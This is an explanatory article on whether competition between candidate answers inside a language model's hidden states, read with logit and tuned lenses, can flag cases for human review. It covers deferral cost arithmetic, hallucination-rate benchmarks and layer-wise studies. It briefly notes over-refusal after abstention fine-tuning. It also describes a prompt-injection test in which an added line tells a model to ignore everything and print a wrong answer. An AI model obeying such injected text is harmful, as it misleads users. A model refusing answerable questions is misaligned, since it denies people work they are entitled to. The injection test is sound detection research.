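# Internal conflict between competing answers as a signal for deferring to humans

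## What internal conflict is and when a model should defer

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answers a question by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Internal conflict occurs when these hidden states strongly represent two or more candidate answers to the same question, even though the model writes only one. A candidate answer is any answer the model could give that a researcher can decode from the hidden states or the output probabilities.

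Internal conflict is of practical interest because it might help decide which cases a person should review. An insurer that runs thousands of claims a day through a model cannot have staff check them all, so it needs a rule for picking some. Many such rules use output confidence, a certainty score taken either from the model's final token probabilities or from what the model writes about its own certainty. Another proposal is to look inside the network and call a person when candidate answers compete there. Whether this picks better cases than output confidence is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what exactly one measures.

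### From a question to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a small model and more in a large one. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, so that the vector at the end of "What is the capital of Australia?" can take in both "capital" and "Australia". It also has a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

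new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The residual stream is a running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. What an early layer adds can therefore survive to the end, but a later layer can also cancel it by adding the opposite. This makes competition between answers possible. One layer can push the vector toward "Sydney" and a later one toward "Canberra", and the vector may hold both for some layers.

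After the last layer comes the final output step. The model takes the vector at the last position and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Only the differences between logits matter here. A lead of 0.46 over a rival gives odds of about 60 to 38, and a lead of 3.5 gives about 97 to 3, so adding three units to the lead late in the network can turn a near tie into apparent certainty. Researchers can also apply the output step to an earlier layer, a method called the logit lens, to see which token scores highest there.

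Most answers are several tokens long, so an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The same answer can also be worded in several ways, and the probabilities of those wordings should be added together. A model that divides its probability evenly between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" has no conflict. Multiple-choice questions avoid these complications because each answer is a single letter. Conflict is also harder to measure when a model writes out its reasoning first. Once the model has written "so the answer must be Canberra", the next token is almost certain, and its high probability mostly reflects the sentence before it. The final probabilities no longer show any earlier competition between answers.

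Researchers often examine hidden states more directly by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from them. For example, they might run a model on five thousand questions, store the hidden state for each, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the mark from the hidden state. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), covers several methods that predict from internal representations whether an answer is accurate. A probe that succeeds has found something in the hidden states that correlates with error, but not necessarily conflict, since a hidden state could indicate that a topic is obscure without representing a second answer.

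Features give a more detailed view of a model's internal state. A sparse autoencoder is trained to split a hidden state into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, so a researcher could measure how active a "Sydney" feature and a "Canberra" feature are separately. In practice, many features have no clear meaning.

### Three invented cases

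Two simple quantities summarise a set of output probabilities. The margin is the gap in score between the leading option and the runner-up. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

With base-2 logarithms, the entropy *H* is measured in bits, and 2 to the power *H* gives an effective number of equally likely answers. One bit of entropy is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and 3 bits is the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely answers.

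The two quantities can differ sharply, as these made-up examples show. In the *close race*, a model gives Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.38 and Melbourne 0.02. In the *scatter*, a user asks for the birthplace of a little-known footballer, and the model gives one town 0.60 and forty other towns 0.01 each. In the *late switch*, the model gives Canberra 0.97 and Sydney 0.03, but Sydney led in the middle layers.

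| Case | Leading answer | Runner-up | Margin | Entropy | Effective number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close race | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 1.09 bits | 2.1 |
| Scatter | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 3.10 bits | 8.6 |
| Late switch | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.19 bits | 1.1 |

A monitor that alerts a person when entropy exceeds 2 bits flags the case where probability is spread over many answers but misses the one where two answers are close. A monitor that alerts a person when the margin between the top two answers falls below 0.3 flags only the close case. A cut-off on the leading probability, say at 0.75, flags both but can't distinguish them, and they may well need different treatment. The footballer's birthplace can be looked up, while competition between two specific answers may indicate an ambiguous question or a common misconception, which a person could settle.

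The late switch passes all of these checks. The model looks nearly certain from its output, and Sydney's earlier lead can't be recovered from the final probabilities. Detecting the switch requires access to the hidden states. The argument for internal signals rests mostly on this case, because in the close race the conflict is already visible in the output and the margin takes no extra computation.

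This case is also the hardest to interpret. Sydney is the city people most readily associate with Australia, so its early lead might only mean that the middle layers retrieved that association and later layers, using more of the question, correctly overrode it. The switch would then be ordinary computation and no reason to defer to a human. It may also not meet the definition of conflict, because Sydney leading at layer 20 and Canberra at layer 40 doesn't show that the hidden states ever represented both strongly at once. Researchers need to show that both answers were strong before calling this conflict, and that it correlates with mistakes before using it for deferral.

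Researchers judge such a signal by its calibration and its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A model is calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 0.80 are correct. AUROC is the chance that an uncertainty score ranks a random error above a random correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if a score gives two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.3, and three right answers 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it ranks the wrong answer higher in five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but make a calibrated score miscalibrated. Studies of internal signals that report only an AUROC therefore leave out the probability that a deferral rule needs to compare with a threshold.

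### What it costs to ask a person

"The model should hold back when unsure" can mean that it should abstain, defer or escalate. A model abstains when it declines to answer. For example, a model assessing a benefit claim might reply that it cannot tell whether the applicant qualifies, which may leave the applicant without a decision. It defers when it passes the case to a person, such as a caseworker, whose decision then stands. It escalates when it hands over a task in progress to a person or a stronger model. For example, a software agent might request documents and fill in half the forms, then pass the file to a supervisor to finish.

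Much of the research concerns only abstention, which Wen and colleagues define as "the refusal to answer a query." They treat it as a matter of degree, with hedged and self-contradictory replies falling between a full answer and a full refusal. In their framework, a system should abstain for any of several reasons: the question has no answer or is ambiguous, the model's confidence in its response is too low, or the question or response goes against human values. Systems usually use a confidence threshold to decide when to abstain, but Wen and colleagues point out that thresholds work poorly when the question is unanswerable or improper. Conflict between answering and refusing also differs from conflict between two answers. For example, a model can refuse to explain how to pick a lock while its hidden states represent a single, correct explanation. Evidence about the first kind of conflict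 therefore has to be applied to the second with care.

For deferral there is a simple rule, and it follows from comparing expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is right on this case, *h* the probability that the human reviewer is right, *L* the cost of an error and *k* the cost of a review. If the model answers, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If the person decides, it is *k* + (1 − *h*)*L*, since reviewers also make mistakes. Deferring is cheaper when

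(1 − *p*)*L* > *k* + (1 − *h*)*L*

Subtracting *L* from both sides, dividing by *L* and changing signs leaves

*p* < *h* − *k*/*L*

Take a reviewer who is right 85% of the time, an error that costs 10 units and a review that costs 1. The threshold is 0.85 − 1/10 = 0.75. At exactly 0.75 both options cost 2.5 units. At 0.60 the model's answer would cost 4 units on average against 2.5 for the review, so the case goes to the person, and at 0.97 it would cost only 0.3, so the model answers. (When developers train a model to defer, they can state the same threshold in terms of rewards.)

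The threshold rises with the error cost *L* but never exceeds *h*, the reviewer's accuracy. It is 0.35 when *L* is 2 and 0.84 when *L* is 100. At the lower error cost, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.35, even if it is more likely wrong than right. If the model is right more often than the available reviewer, then by this calculation deferring doesn't help, however large *L* is.

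The formula assumes, surely wrongly, that *h* is the same for every case. Questions that divide a model may also divide people. If reviewers are right only 65% of the time when the model's top answers are nearly tied, the threshold for those cases falls to 0.55, and a case at 0.60 should stay with the model after all. A useful signal therefore has to identify cases where a person would do better than the model, which are not always the cases where the model does badly. The review cost also varies, because a reviewer with two hundred cases waiting works differently from one with five.

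Entropy, margin and conflict do not appear in the rule, so they matter only if they improve the estimate of *p*. In the late-switch example, suppose 1,000 answers all have an output probability of 0.97, and the model is perfectly calibrated, so 970 are right. Fifty of the 1,000 had a different leading answer in the middle layers, and only 35 of those (70%) are right, compared with about 98% of the other 950. Nothing in the output separates the two groups, but the 50 fall below the threshold of 0.75. Sending them to the reviewer costs 50 × 2.5 = 125 units, while leaving them with the model would cost 50 × 3 = 150, so deferring reduces the total cost from 300 units to 275.

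That saves about 8%, using numbers chosen to favour the idea. If the model had been right on 40 of those 50 cases, the signal would still have picked out unusually risky answers, but acting on it would have lost money. An internal signal can predict errors better than chance and still identify too few cases where deferring is worthwhile to justify reading it.

### How often leading models guess

Deferring only when the model says it doesn't know would be the simplest rule, but it would work poorly for several of the strongest models of late 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions that a model may decline to answer without penalty, and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. The firm's page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including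 partial answers and questions the model declined to answer. The rate by itself therefore doesn't measure how often the model is wrong overall.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-6 Astra. The rates for Google's models were far lower, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A rule that deferred only when the model declined to answer would miss at least 59% of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed on this test, but few of those Gemini 4 Argon failed.

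A model with a low rate is not necessarily the better model. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more than Gemini 4 Argon, but it also answered more questions correctly, 58% against about 48%. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the Gemini figures suggest, then it was right on roughly 65% of questions and wrong on 17%, against 58% and under 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Which of those two is preferable depends on *L*. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank, guessing makes sense, and a developer who tunes a model on tests scored that way should expect it to guess. Conversely, Wen and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning models to abstain made them decline questions they should have answered.

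Rates this far apart among models of similar strength suggest that developers largely determine how willing a model is to answer. High rates were already a problem a year earlier. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) and found rates of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort and 64% for Grok 4, with both models right on 39% of questions. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the recent ones because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed the questions that were public or had become too easy, and added new ones.

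The benchmark measures only behaviour and does not record token probabilities. A model may well produce a wrong birthplace at a probability of 0.3, which a monitor could catch without access to the hidden states. So the figures are strong evidence against relying on a model's readiness to answer, but they do not show how reliable its token probabilities are. The developers of the tested models also do not give customers access to the hidden states, so a hospital or an insurer that rents one of these models could not look for a late switch, and only the developer could build a monitor that does.

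### Where the idea comes from

The idea that competition between responses should trigger a request for help comes from psychology. Psychologists use the term cognitive control for the processes that keep a person on task despite habit and distraction, but for a long time their theories barely explained how those processes start. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (2001), Botvinick, Braver and colleagues objected that without such an explanation, control is a homunculus, a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in. They proposed a loop in which one system measures conflict between processes running at the same time and passes the measurement to the centres responsible for control, which then strengthen their influence.

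Their standard example is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word and name the colour of the ink. They are slower when the word "red" appears in green than when it appears in red, because reading is automatic and interferes with naming the colour. The interference shrinks when mismatches are frequent, and it is larger on the first trial or two of a block than on later trials. Both findings are consistent with a system that increases control after it detects conflict.

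Botvinick and colleagues cited activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, as evidence that the brain contains such a monitor. Brain scans had shown that the region is more active when people override a habitual response, make errors, or choose among several acceptable responses. This last case matters for using conflict as an alarm, because it produces conflict even though no answer is wrong. They then ran two sets of computer simulations. One applied a numerical measure of conflict to existing models of such tasks, and the other linked that measure to control and reproduced several patterns in human behaviour. The general idea had precursors, including Soar, an artificial intelligence architecture from 1987 that starts problem solving when it reaches an impasse, such as when it selects incompatible rules at the same moment.

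Even Schmidt (2019), a critic of the theory, calls it extremely popular. But some researchers doubted that people adjust after conflict, since repeated stimuli could produce the same pattern. The brain-imaging study *Anterior cingulate conflict monitoring and adjustments in control* controlled for repetition in a Stroop task and found that conflict-related activity in the anterior cingulate predicted later adjustments in both behaviour and the prefrontal cortex.

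Even if the theory is right about people, it supports deferral only by analogy. In people, conflict prompts the same brain to make more effort, which is enough on a Stroop trial because the correct colour is on the screen. More effort may not help a model that has two competing answers for someone's birthplace. That is a reason to defer to a human, but it doesn't come from the psychological evidence.

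*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025), a small study, looked for the loop in machines. Hu showed images of two coloured words to 13 models that take both pictures and text, and had them name the ink colours. When the second word's ink didn't match its meaning, 12 of the 13 models gave the correct colour a higher probability if the first word had also been a mismatch, as conflict monitoring predicts. The exception was a large model that made no errors in any condition. Hu concedes that a mismatched first word might instead help by making the instructions clearer.

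Hu then searched one small model, InternVL 3.5 4B, for features that respond to conflict, and found a group of them in layers 24 and 25. Switching off this group raised errors on a mismatched second word from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word matched, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it didn't. Errors on a matching second word hardly changed. This suggests that the features help resolve conflict, though they are also active in many unrelated contexts and have no clear description.

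This group of features responded more strongly after a mismatched first word, where the intact model erred on 2.5% of trials, than after a matching one, where it erred on 17.5%. A monitor that deferred to a person whenever these features were highly active would therefore have handed over the trials where the model was less likely to err and left it to handle the rest.

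## Reading the leading answer at each layer

To detect a late switch, a researcher has to turn a middle layer's hidden state into an answer. The usual tool is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. Applying it at every layer gives a sequence of leading answers, such as Sydney at layer 20 and Canberra at layer 40, without changing the model. It requires access to the hidden states, so the studies use open models, which mostly have fewer than 15 billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

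### Decoding a hidden state

Let *h*ₗ be the vector after layer *l*. Every layer only adds to the vector, so the final logits are

logits = LayerNorm(*h*ₗ + all later updates) × *W*

Here LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, and the matrix *W* holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero:

LogitLens(*h*ₗ) = LayerNorm(*h*ₗ) × *W*

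A toy model with two numbers in its hidden state shows the arithmetic, leaving out LayerNorm. Let the direction for Canberra be (2, 1) and the direction for Sydney (1, 2), and let the vector at layer 20 be (0.5, 2). Each logit is the sum of the products of matching entries:

Canberra: 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3
Sydney: 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 4.5

Sydney's logit is 1.5 higher than Canberra's, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.82 for Sydney. If the later layers then add (3, −2), the final vector is (3.5, 0). The logits are then 7 for Canberra and 3.5 for Sydney, so Canberra wins with a probability of 0.97.

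Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a small correction for each layer, a matrix *A*ₗ and a vector *b*ₗ:

TunedLens(*h*ₗ) = LogitLens(*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ)

Training adjusts *A*ₗ and *b*ₗ to make the decoded probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. It doesn't use correct answers, so it doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

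The correction can change which answer leads. Suppose that the toy model's later layers add (2, −1) on average over many texts, and that the tuned lens has learned to add exactly that. It then decodes the layer-20 vector as (2.5, 1), with logits of 6 for Canberra and 4.5 for Sydney. The same hidden state now gives Canberra 0.82, where the logit lens gave Sydney 0.82. Both readings are legitimate. The logit lens estimates what the model would output if it stopped at layer 20, and the tuned lens estimates the final output from the state at layer 20. Someone looking for conflict should probably be wary of the tuned lens, since its training favours the eventual winner and may hide a rival that later layers usually discard.

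### Where the lenses mislead

The logit lens often decodes early layers badly. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no plausible predictions for several model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In BLOOM and the small model OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. The lens also systematically favours some tokens over others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 or 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits. These errors arise partly because a network can store the same information in different directions at different depths, while the output step fits only the last layer's directions. The tuned lens had much less bias.

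Bias of this kind can be mistaken for conflict. In one logic test, the next-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question was. Anyone taking the lens at face value would have concluded that the model switched answers at the last layer every time it answered "False". Xie, Guo and colleagues noticed this in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* and rebalanced the predictions at each layer before using them.

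Another difficulty is that a middle layer may not represent any of the permitted answers. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three models whether news articles were real or fake, with A and B as the options. In the middle layers the top token was often an ordinary word, and accuracy stayed near zero until about layer 22 of 32. If a researcher compares only A and B, one of them always leads, even at a layer that represents neither.

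*Wrong Before Right* (2026) controls for token bias by comparing 278 pairs of contexts that share the same two possible answers and differ only in an operator such as a negation. At each layer, it computes the margin between the two answers in each context and subtracts one margin from the other, which cancels out any fixed preference for one token. The paper reports correct outputs that form late, after the middle layers have favored the wrong answer. Late switches can therefore be corrections, as in the Canberra example.

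A lens may decode an answer accurately even if later layers don't use the information it decodes. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the tuned lens, erased each one, and measured how much the model's own output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In a related test on a smaller model, the lens and the output responded more similarly at later layers than at early ones. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction of the answer token from the hidden states of models solving reasoning problems. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter one.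 So the lenses pick up information that affects the output, at least in the later layers, but an answer decoded from the first third of the network deserves much less trust.

### Agreement between layers during reasoning

The strongest evidence that these readings track mistakes comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2024, Xie and colleagues proposed a score called internal consistency, which is the share of layers whose leading answer matches the final one. For a model with *L* layers,

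internal consistency = (1 / (*L* − 1)) Σₗ 1{*ŷ*ₗ = *ŷ*}

where *ŷ*ₗ is the answer decoded at layer *l*, *ŷ* is the final answer, and the sum runs over every layer but the last. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. They take the reading at the token where the model, having finished its reasoning, writes "True" or "False".

One of their examples gives Mistral-7B a list of rules about invented creatures and asks whether Polly, who is a jompus, is amenable. In one attempt the model follows the rules from jompus to tumpus to yumpus and correctly concludes that she isn't. In another it makes up a rule that jompuses are impuses and concludes that she is. Internal consistency was 0.875 for the correct attempt and 0.656 for the wrong one.

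Wrong answers had lower internal consistency than right ones, on average, across four models and four true-or-false datasets covering reading comprehension, coin flips and logic. Xie and colleagues then used internal consistency to improve accuracy. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and took a vote that gave more weight to the more consistent chains.

The reported improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 points match the gap between weighting votes by internal consistency and taking a single answer without a vote, and much of that gap comes from voting itself. Across the eight combinations of model and prompting style, weighting by internal consistency scored on average 0.9 points higher than a plain vote and only 0.3 points higher than a vote weighted by the output margin, which did better in three of the eight.

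Xie and colleagues improved the method by learning a separate weight for each layer from 500 examples per dataset. The weighted version beat the margin by 0.8 to 3.1 points. Weights learned on one logic dataset worked almost as well on the others, so some layers seem to be consistently more informative. But the margin received no comparable tuning, so the comparison isn't quite even.

Step-by-step reasoning may also create some of the disagreement that the score measures. It lowered the models' internal consistency, while worked examples generally raised it. Xie and colleagues found that the middle layers attend most to the question and the reasoning, while the feed-forward steps that determine the output are concentrated near the end of the network. They suggest that the late layers sometimes fail to use the results from the middle layers.

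### Measuring change without decoding an answer

Other methods skip the answers and compare hidden states directly. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, do this while the model is writing. Their method, CoCoA, generates several continuations wherever more than one next token is reasonably probable, and penalises those whose hidden states change a lot across the middle third of the network. For each continuation they average the hidden states of its tokens at every layer, giving a vector *H*ⱼ for layer *j*, and compute

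*D* = (1/*N*) Σⱼ [1 − cos(*H*ⱼ, *H*ⱼ₊₁)]

where *N* is the number of middle layers and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Their preferred version picks the continuation with the highest value of

log *p* × (1 + *αD*)

where *p* is its probability and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Because log *p* is negative, a larger *D* lowers the score, and it does so most for improbable text.

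They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into repeating common falsehoods. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose from 37.8% to 50.2%. The score reached 42.2% with *α* set to zero, which removes the penalty based on the layers and leaves only the comparison of longer stretches of text. On truthfulness alone, about 10 of the 14 points gained came without the penalty. With two larger Qwen models, the combined score was slightly lower than with ordinary decoding.

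*D* also doesn't measure conflict between answers. In the toy model, moving from (1, 1.1) to (1.1, 1) switches the leader from Sydney to Canberra, yet *D* is only 0.005. Moving from (1, 0) to (2, 1.9) keeps Canberra in front but gives a *D* of 0.275, about sixty times as large. Hidden states can change a lot while the network forms a single answer.

In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues use vectors rather than decoded answers because the decoded probabilities of individual tokens changed very irregularly from layer to layer. They measure how closely each layer's hidden state resembles the final layer's, and count a token as confident if this resemblance is stable early on and then rises quickly. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score had an AUROC of 0.84 for detecting errors on Natural Questions, a set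 of real search queries.

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) started from nearly the opposite intuition, that an answer refined slowly over the second half of the network deserves more trust than one that changes drastically in the last few layers. They decoded a whole string of text from each layer, scored its similarity to the final output, and trained a classifier on those scores and the output confidence, without building the intuition into the method. The task was to decide whether to execute a command that a model had written for an outside tool, such as a search service or a file system.

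Compared with simply recalibrating the model's output confidence, the layer features improved decisions but not calibration. For Llama-3-8B, the new method and simple recalibration both had a calibration error of about 0.04, against 0.184 for the raw confidence. Decisions were scored by giving 1 point for executing a correct command, 0 for doing nothing and a negative score for executing a wrong command. Averaged over all levels of risk, the best version of the method scored 0.144, against 0.118 for the best recalibrated confidence. The gains were somewhat larger for the two other models. This is evidence that middle layers add information about errors, but it doesn't show that competing answers explain the gains, because a trained classifier can use any pattern in the similarities.

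### Right and wrong answers settle at the same layers

If a model uses more layers to reach an answer when it is uncertain, its answer should settle at a later layer. Researchers measure this with prediction depth, the layer after which the leading answer stops changing. Belrose and colleagues checked the measure on Pythia 12B by comparing it with how late in training the model learned each example. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all eleven tasks they report, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was negative on two, so the choice of lens can reverse a conclusion.

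In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) asked whether prediction depth separates right answers from wrong ones. They ran five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 11 multiple-choice datasets and used the tuned lens to decode the probability of each answer letter at every layer. They then averaged the probability curves for the letter the model chose, separately for questions it got right and wrong.

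Whether the answer was right or wrong, the winning letter's probability stayed low for much of the network and then jumped at the same layers. After the jump, it levelled off at a lower value for wrong answers, but that difference lasted until the final layer, where it can be read from the output. The distributions of prediction depth also peaked at the same layers for right and wrong answers.

Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later than correct ones. Kim and colleagues computed the correlation between being wrong and prediction depth for every model and dataset, and report that 97% of the correlations were positive and 80% were below 0.3. For the 85 correlations they print, the figures are 95% and 68%, so the relationship is weak, but slightly stronger than their summary suggests. The highest correlation is 0.48. If half the answers were wrong and depths followed a bell curve in each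 group, a correlation of 0.3 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.67, and 0.2 to about 0.61. A monitor using this signal could do only slightly better than chance.

The signal may grow with a model's ability. In two of the five models, the gap in depth between right and wrong answers was significantly larger on datasets where the model did well, and in a third model the difference was close to significant. The two largest models showed no such trend, so these results give little reason to expect much stronger signals from the leading models of 2026.

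### Confident errors settle late, and so do confident correct answers

Kim and colleagues included all wrong answers, many of which a confidence threshold would catch. Wrong answers are harder to catch when the output looks nearly certain. Huang, Li and colleagues studied these cases in *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026), which compares base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. Across five pairs of models and 22,267 factual questions, the base models assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to between 38 and 104 wrong answers. The instruction-tuned versions did so for between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

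Huang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to confident answers from two of the pairs, using up to 500 wrong and 500 correct answers per model. The table gives the average prediction depth.

| Model | Layers | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, base | 32 | 27.94 | 27.19 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 32 | 28.36 | 27.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36 | 32.12 | 31.59 |
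| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 36 | 35.34 | 35.35 |

In every group, the leading answer settles in the last 15% of the network. Wrong answers settle about one layer later than correct ones in the tuned Mistral model, and at the same layer in the tuned Qwen model. As a detector of errors, prediction depth had an AUROC of 0.608 for Mistral and 0.499 for Qwen, the latter no better than chance. The entropy of the final layer did better on both, at 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen.

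In these models, the leading token changes late in nearly every confident answer, right or wrong, so a late change does very little to help a monitor identify the wrong ones.

The margins follow the same pattern. In Mistral they stay below about 0.3 for the first 26 layers and then grow past 4 within three layers, enough for odds of 55 to 1 over the runner-up. Confident correct answers show the same surge. This is partly because Huang and colleagues chose both groups for their high final probability, but the same selection would apply to a monitor meant to catch errors that pass a confidence threshold. The flat early margins may also come partly from the logit lens, because a hidden state that doesn't yet use the last layer's directions will look undecided whatever it contains. A tuned lens might show earlier preferences, and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* describes the logit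 lens as a conservative estimate of when a model commits to an answer.

Further training seems to inflate the late margins. Huang and colleagues followed one Llama model through its published training stages and counted 63 confident errors in the base version, 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The average margin on the answer's first token rose at each stage, from 1.26 to 2.02.

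Late layers sometimes lower confidence instead of raising it. In the fake-news study, Singh and colleagues found that all three models became overconfident when an answer first emerged, then became less confident in the final layers. On one dataset, Llama-3-8B ended with 87% accuracy and an average gap of only 0.016 between confidence and accuracy. When the articles had been rewritten in the style of other publications, accuracy fell sharply but confidence stayed near 0.95. A large late change in confidence can therefore be a correction or the start of a confident error.

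The hidden states do contain information about these errors. Huang and colleagues trained probes on three versions of Mistral-7B to separate confident correct answers from confident wrong ones. At layers 16 and 24, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81. Like any probes, though, they may be detecting something other than a rival answer.

### Why the findings differ

The positive and negative results are easier to reconcile because the studies compare different things. Xie and colleagues' gains come from choosing among 40 attempts at the same question, so difficulty is held fixed and the score only has to detect faulty chains of reasoning. Kim and colleagues compare different questions, each answered once with no written reasoning. Deferral is closer to Kim and colleagues' task, since a monitor has to decide which of a thousand claims a person should see. A score that picks the better of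 two attempts at one claim may still rank different claims poorly.

Averaging also hides some conflicts. Kim and colleagues merge all the losing letters into one curve. If the winner has 0.50 at some layer, the other three letters might have 0.46, 0.02 and 0.02, which is a close race, or about 0.17 each, which is a scatter. The merged curve would be the same in both cases. Averages over thousands of questions could also conceal a small group with unusual histories, like the 50 answers out of 1,000 in the earlier example. The weak correlations show that such a group can't be large or distinctive enough to dominate, but it could still exist.

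The scores also disagree about what a settled answer looks like. Take a model with nine layers, where C stands for Canberra and S for Sydney:

- CCCCCCCSC has an internal consistency of 7/8, or 0.875, but a prediction depth of 9, the latest possible.
- SSSSCCCCC has an internal consistency of 4/8, or 0.5, but a prediction depth of 5.

Internal consistency rates the top sequence as the safer answer, while prediction depth rates the bottom one as safer. A brief change in the leading answer near the final layer barely affects internal consistency but determines prediction depth. Studies using the two measures could easily reach different conclusions about the same model.

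The trajectories can stand out when a prompt contains an injected instruction. Belrose and colleagues added a line to multiple-choice prompts telling Pythia 12B to ignore everything else and print a randomly chosen wrong answer. A standard outlier detector, given each option's probability at every layer, identified the altered prompts almost perfectly on five of nine tasks and had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.81 on the other four. But a detector using the hidden state of a single middle layer did at least as well on most tasks, so following the answer through the layers was mostly unnecessary.

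None of these scores establishes that two candidate answers were strong at the same time, which is what internal conflict means. The confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox* mostly don't look like conflict. Before the late surge, entropy in Mistral was above 2 nats, equivalent to more than seven equally likely tokens, which resembles probability scattered over many tokens more than a close race between two. The correct answer was rarely close to the top either. On questions about obscure facts, its first token had a median rank of 42 in Mistral and 16 in Qwen, behind many word fragments and punctuation marks. On questions about better-known facts, the median rank was 5 or 6, so any confident errors that do come from a contest between a right and a wrong answer are more likely to be found there.

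## Experiments that set two answers against each other

When a model answers an ordinary question, nobody knows in advance which rival answer to look for in its hidden states. Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating a conflict, typically by taking a question the model answers correctly and adding text that supports a different answer. They then track both answers through the network, which makes it much easier to show that the two were strong at the same time. But because the rival answer comes from the prompt, the results are harder to apply to mistakes a model makes without such text.

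### A memorised fact against a false statement

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can continue by recalling "Apple" from its training or by copying "Google" from the previous sentence. They made 10,000 such prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true facts with plausible false ones, and mainly studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters. GPT-2 scored the false token above the true one in 96% of cases.

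To find out how "Google" ends up with the higher score, they applied the logit lens at every layer and token position. In the early layers, the score for "Apple" is highest at the position of "iPhone", and the score for "Google" is highest at the word "Google". Attention then carries both to the last position, where the model computes the next token. There, the average logits of the true and false tokens both rise from below 1 to around 15, and the false token starts to pull ahead after the fifth layer. The true token's logit keeps rising even as it falls behind, which looks much more like internal conflict than the late switches in the layer-by-layer studies.

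Every step adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can also measure how much each step contributes to the result:

Δ = logit added to the false token − logit added to the true token

A positive Δ favours "Google". Attention steps had larger values than feed-forward steps in almost every layer. Each attention step has several heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own attention weights, which set how much one position takes from each earlier one. A few heads in the later layers supplied most of the contributions favouring the false token. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10 (the labels give layer and head), supplied about 70% of the contributions favouring the true token.

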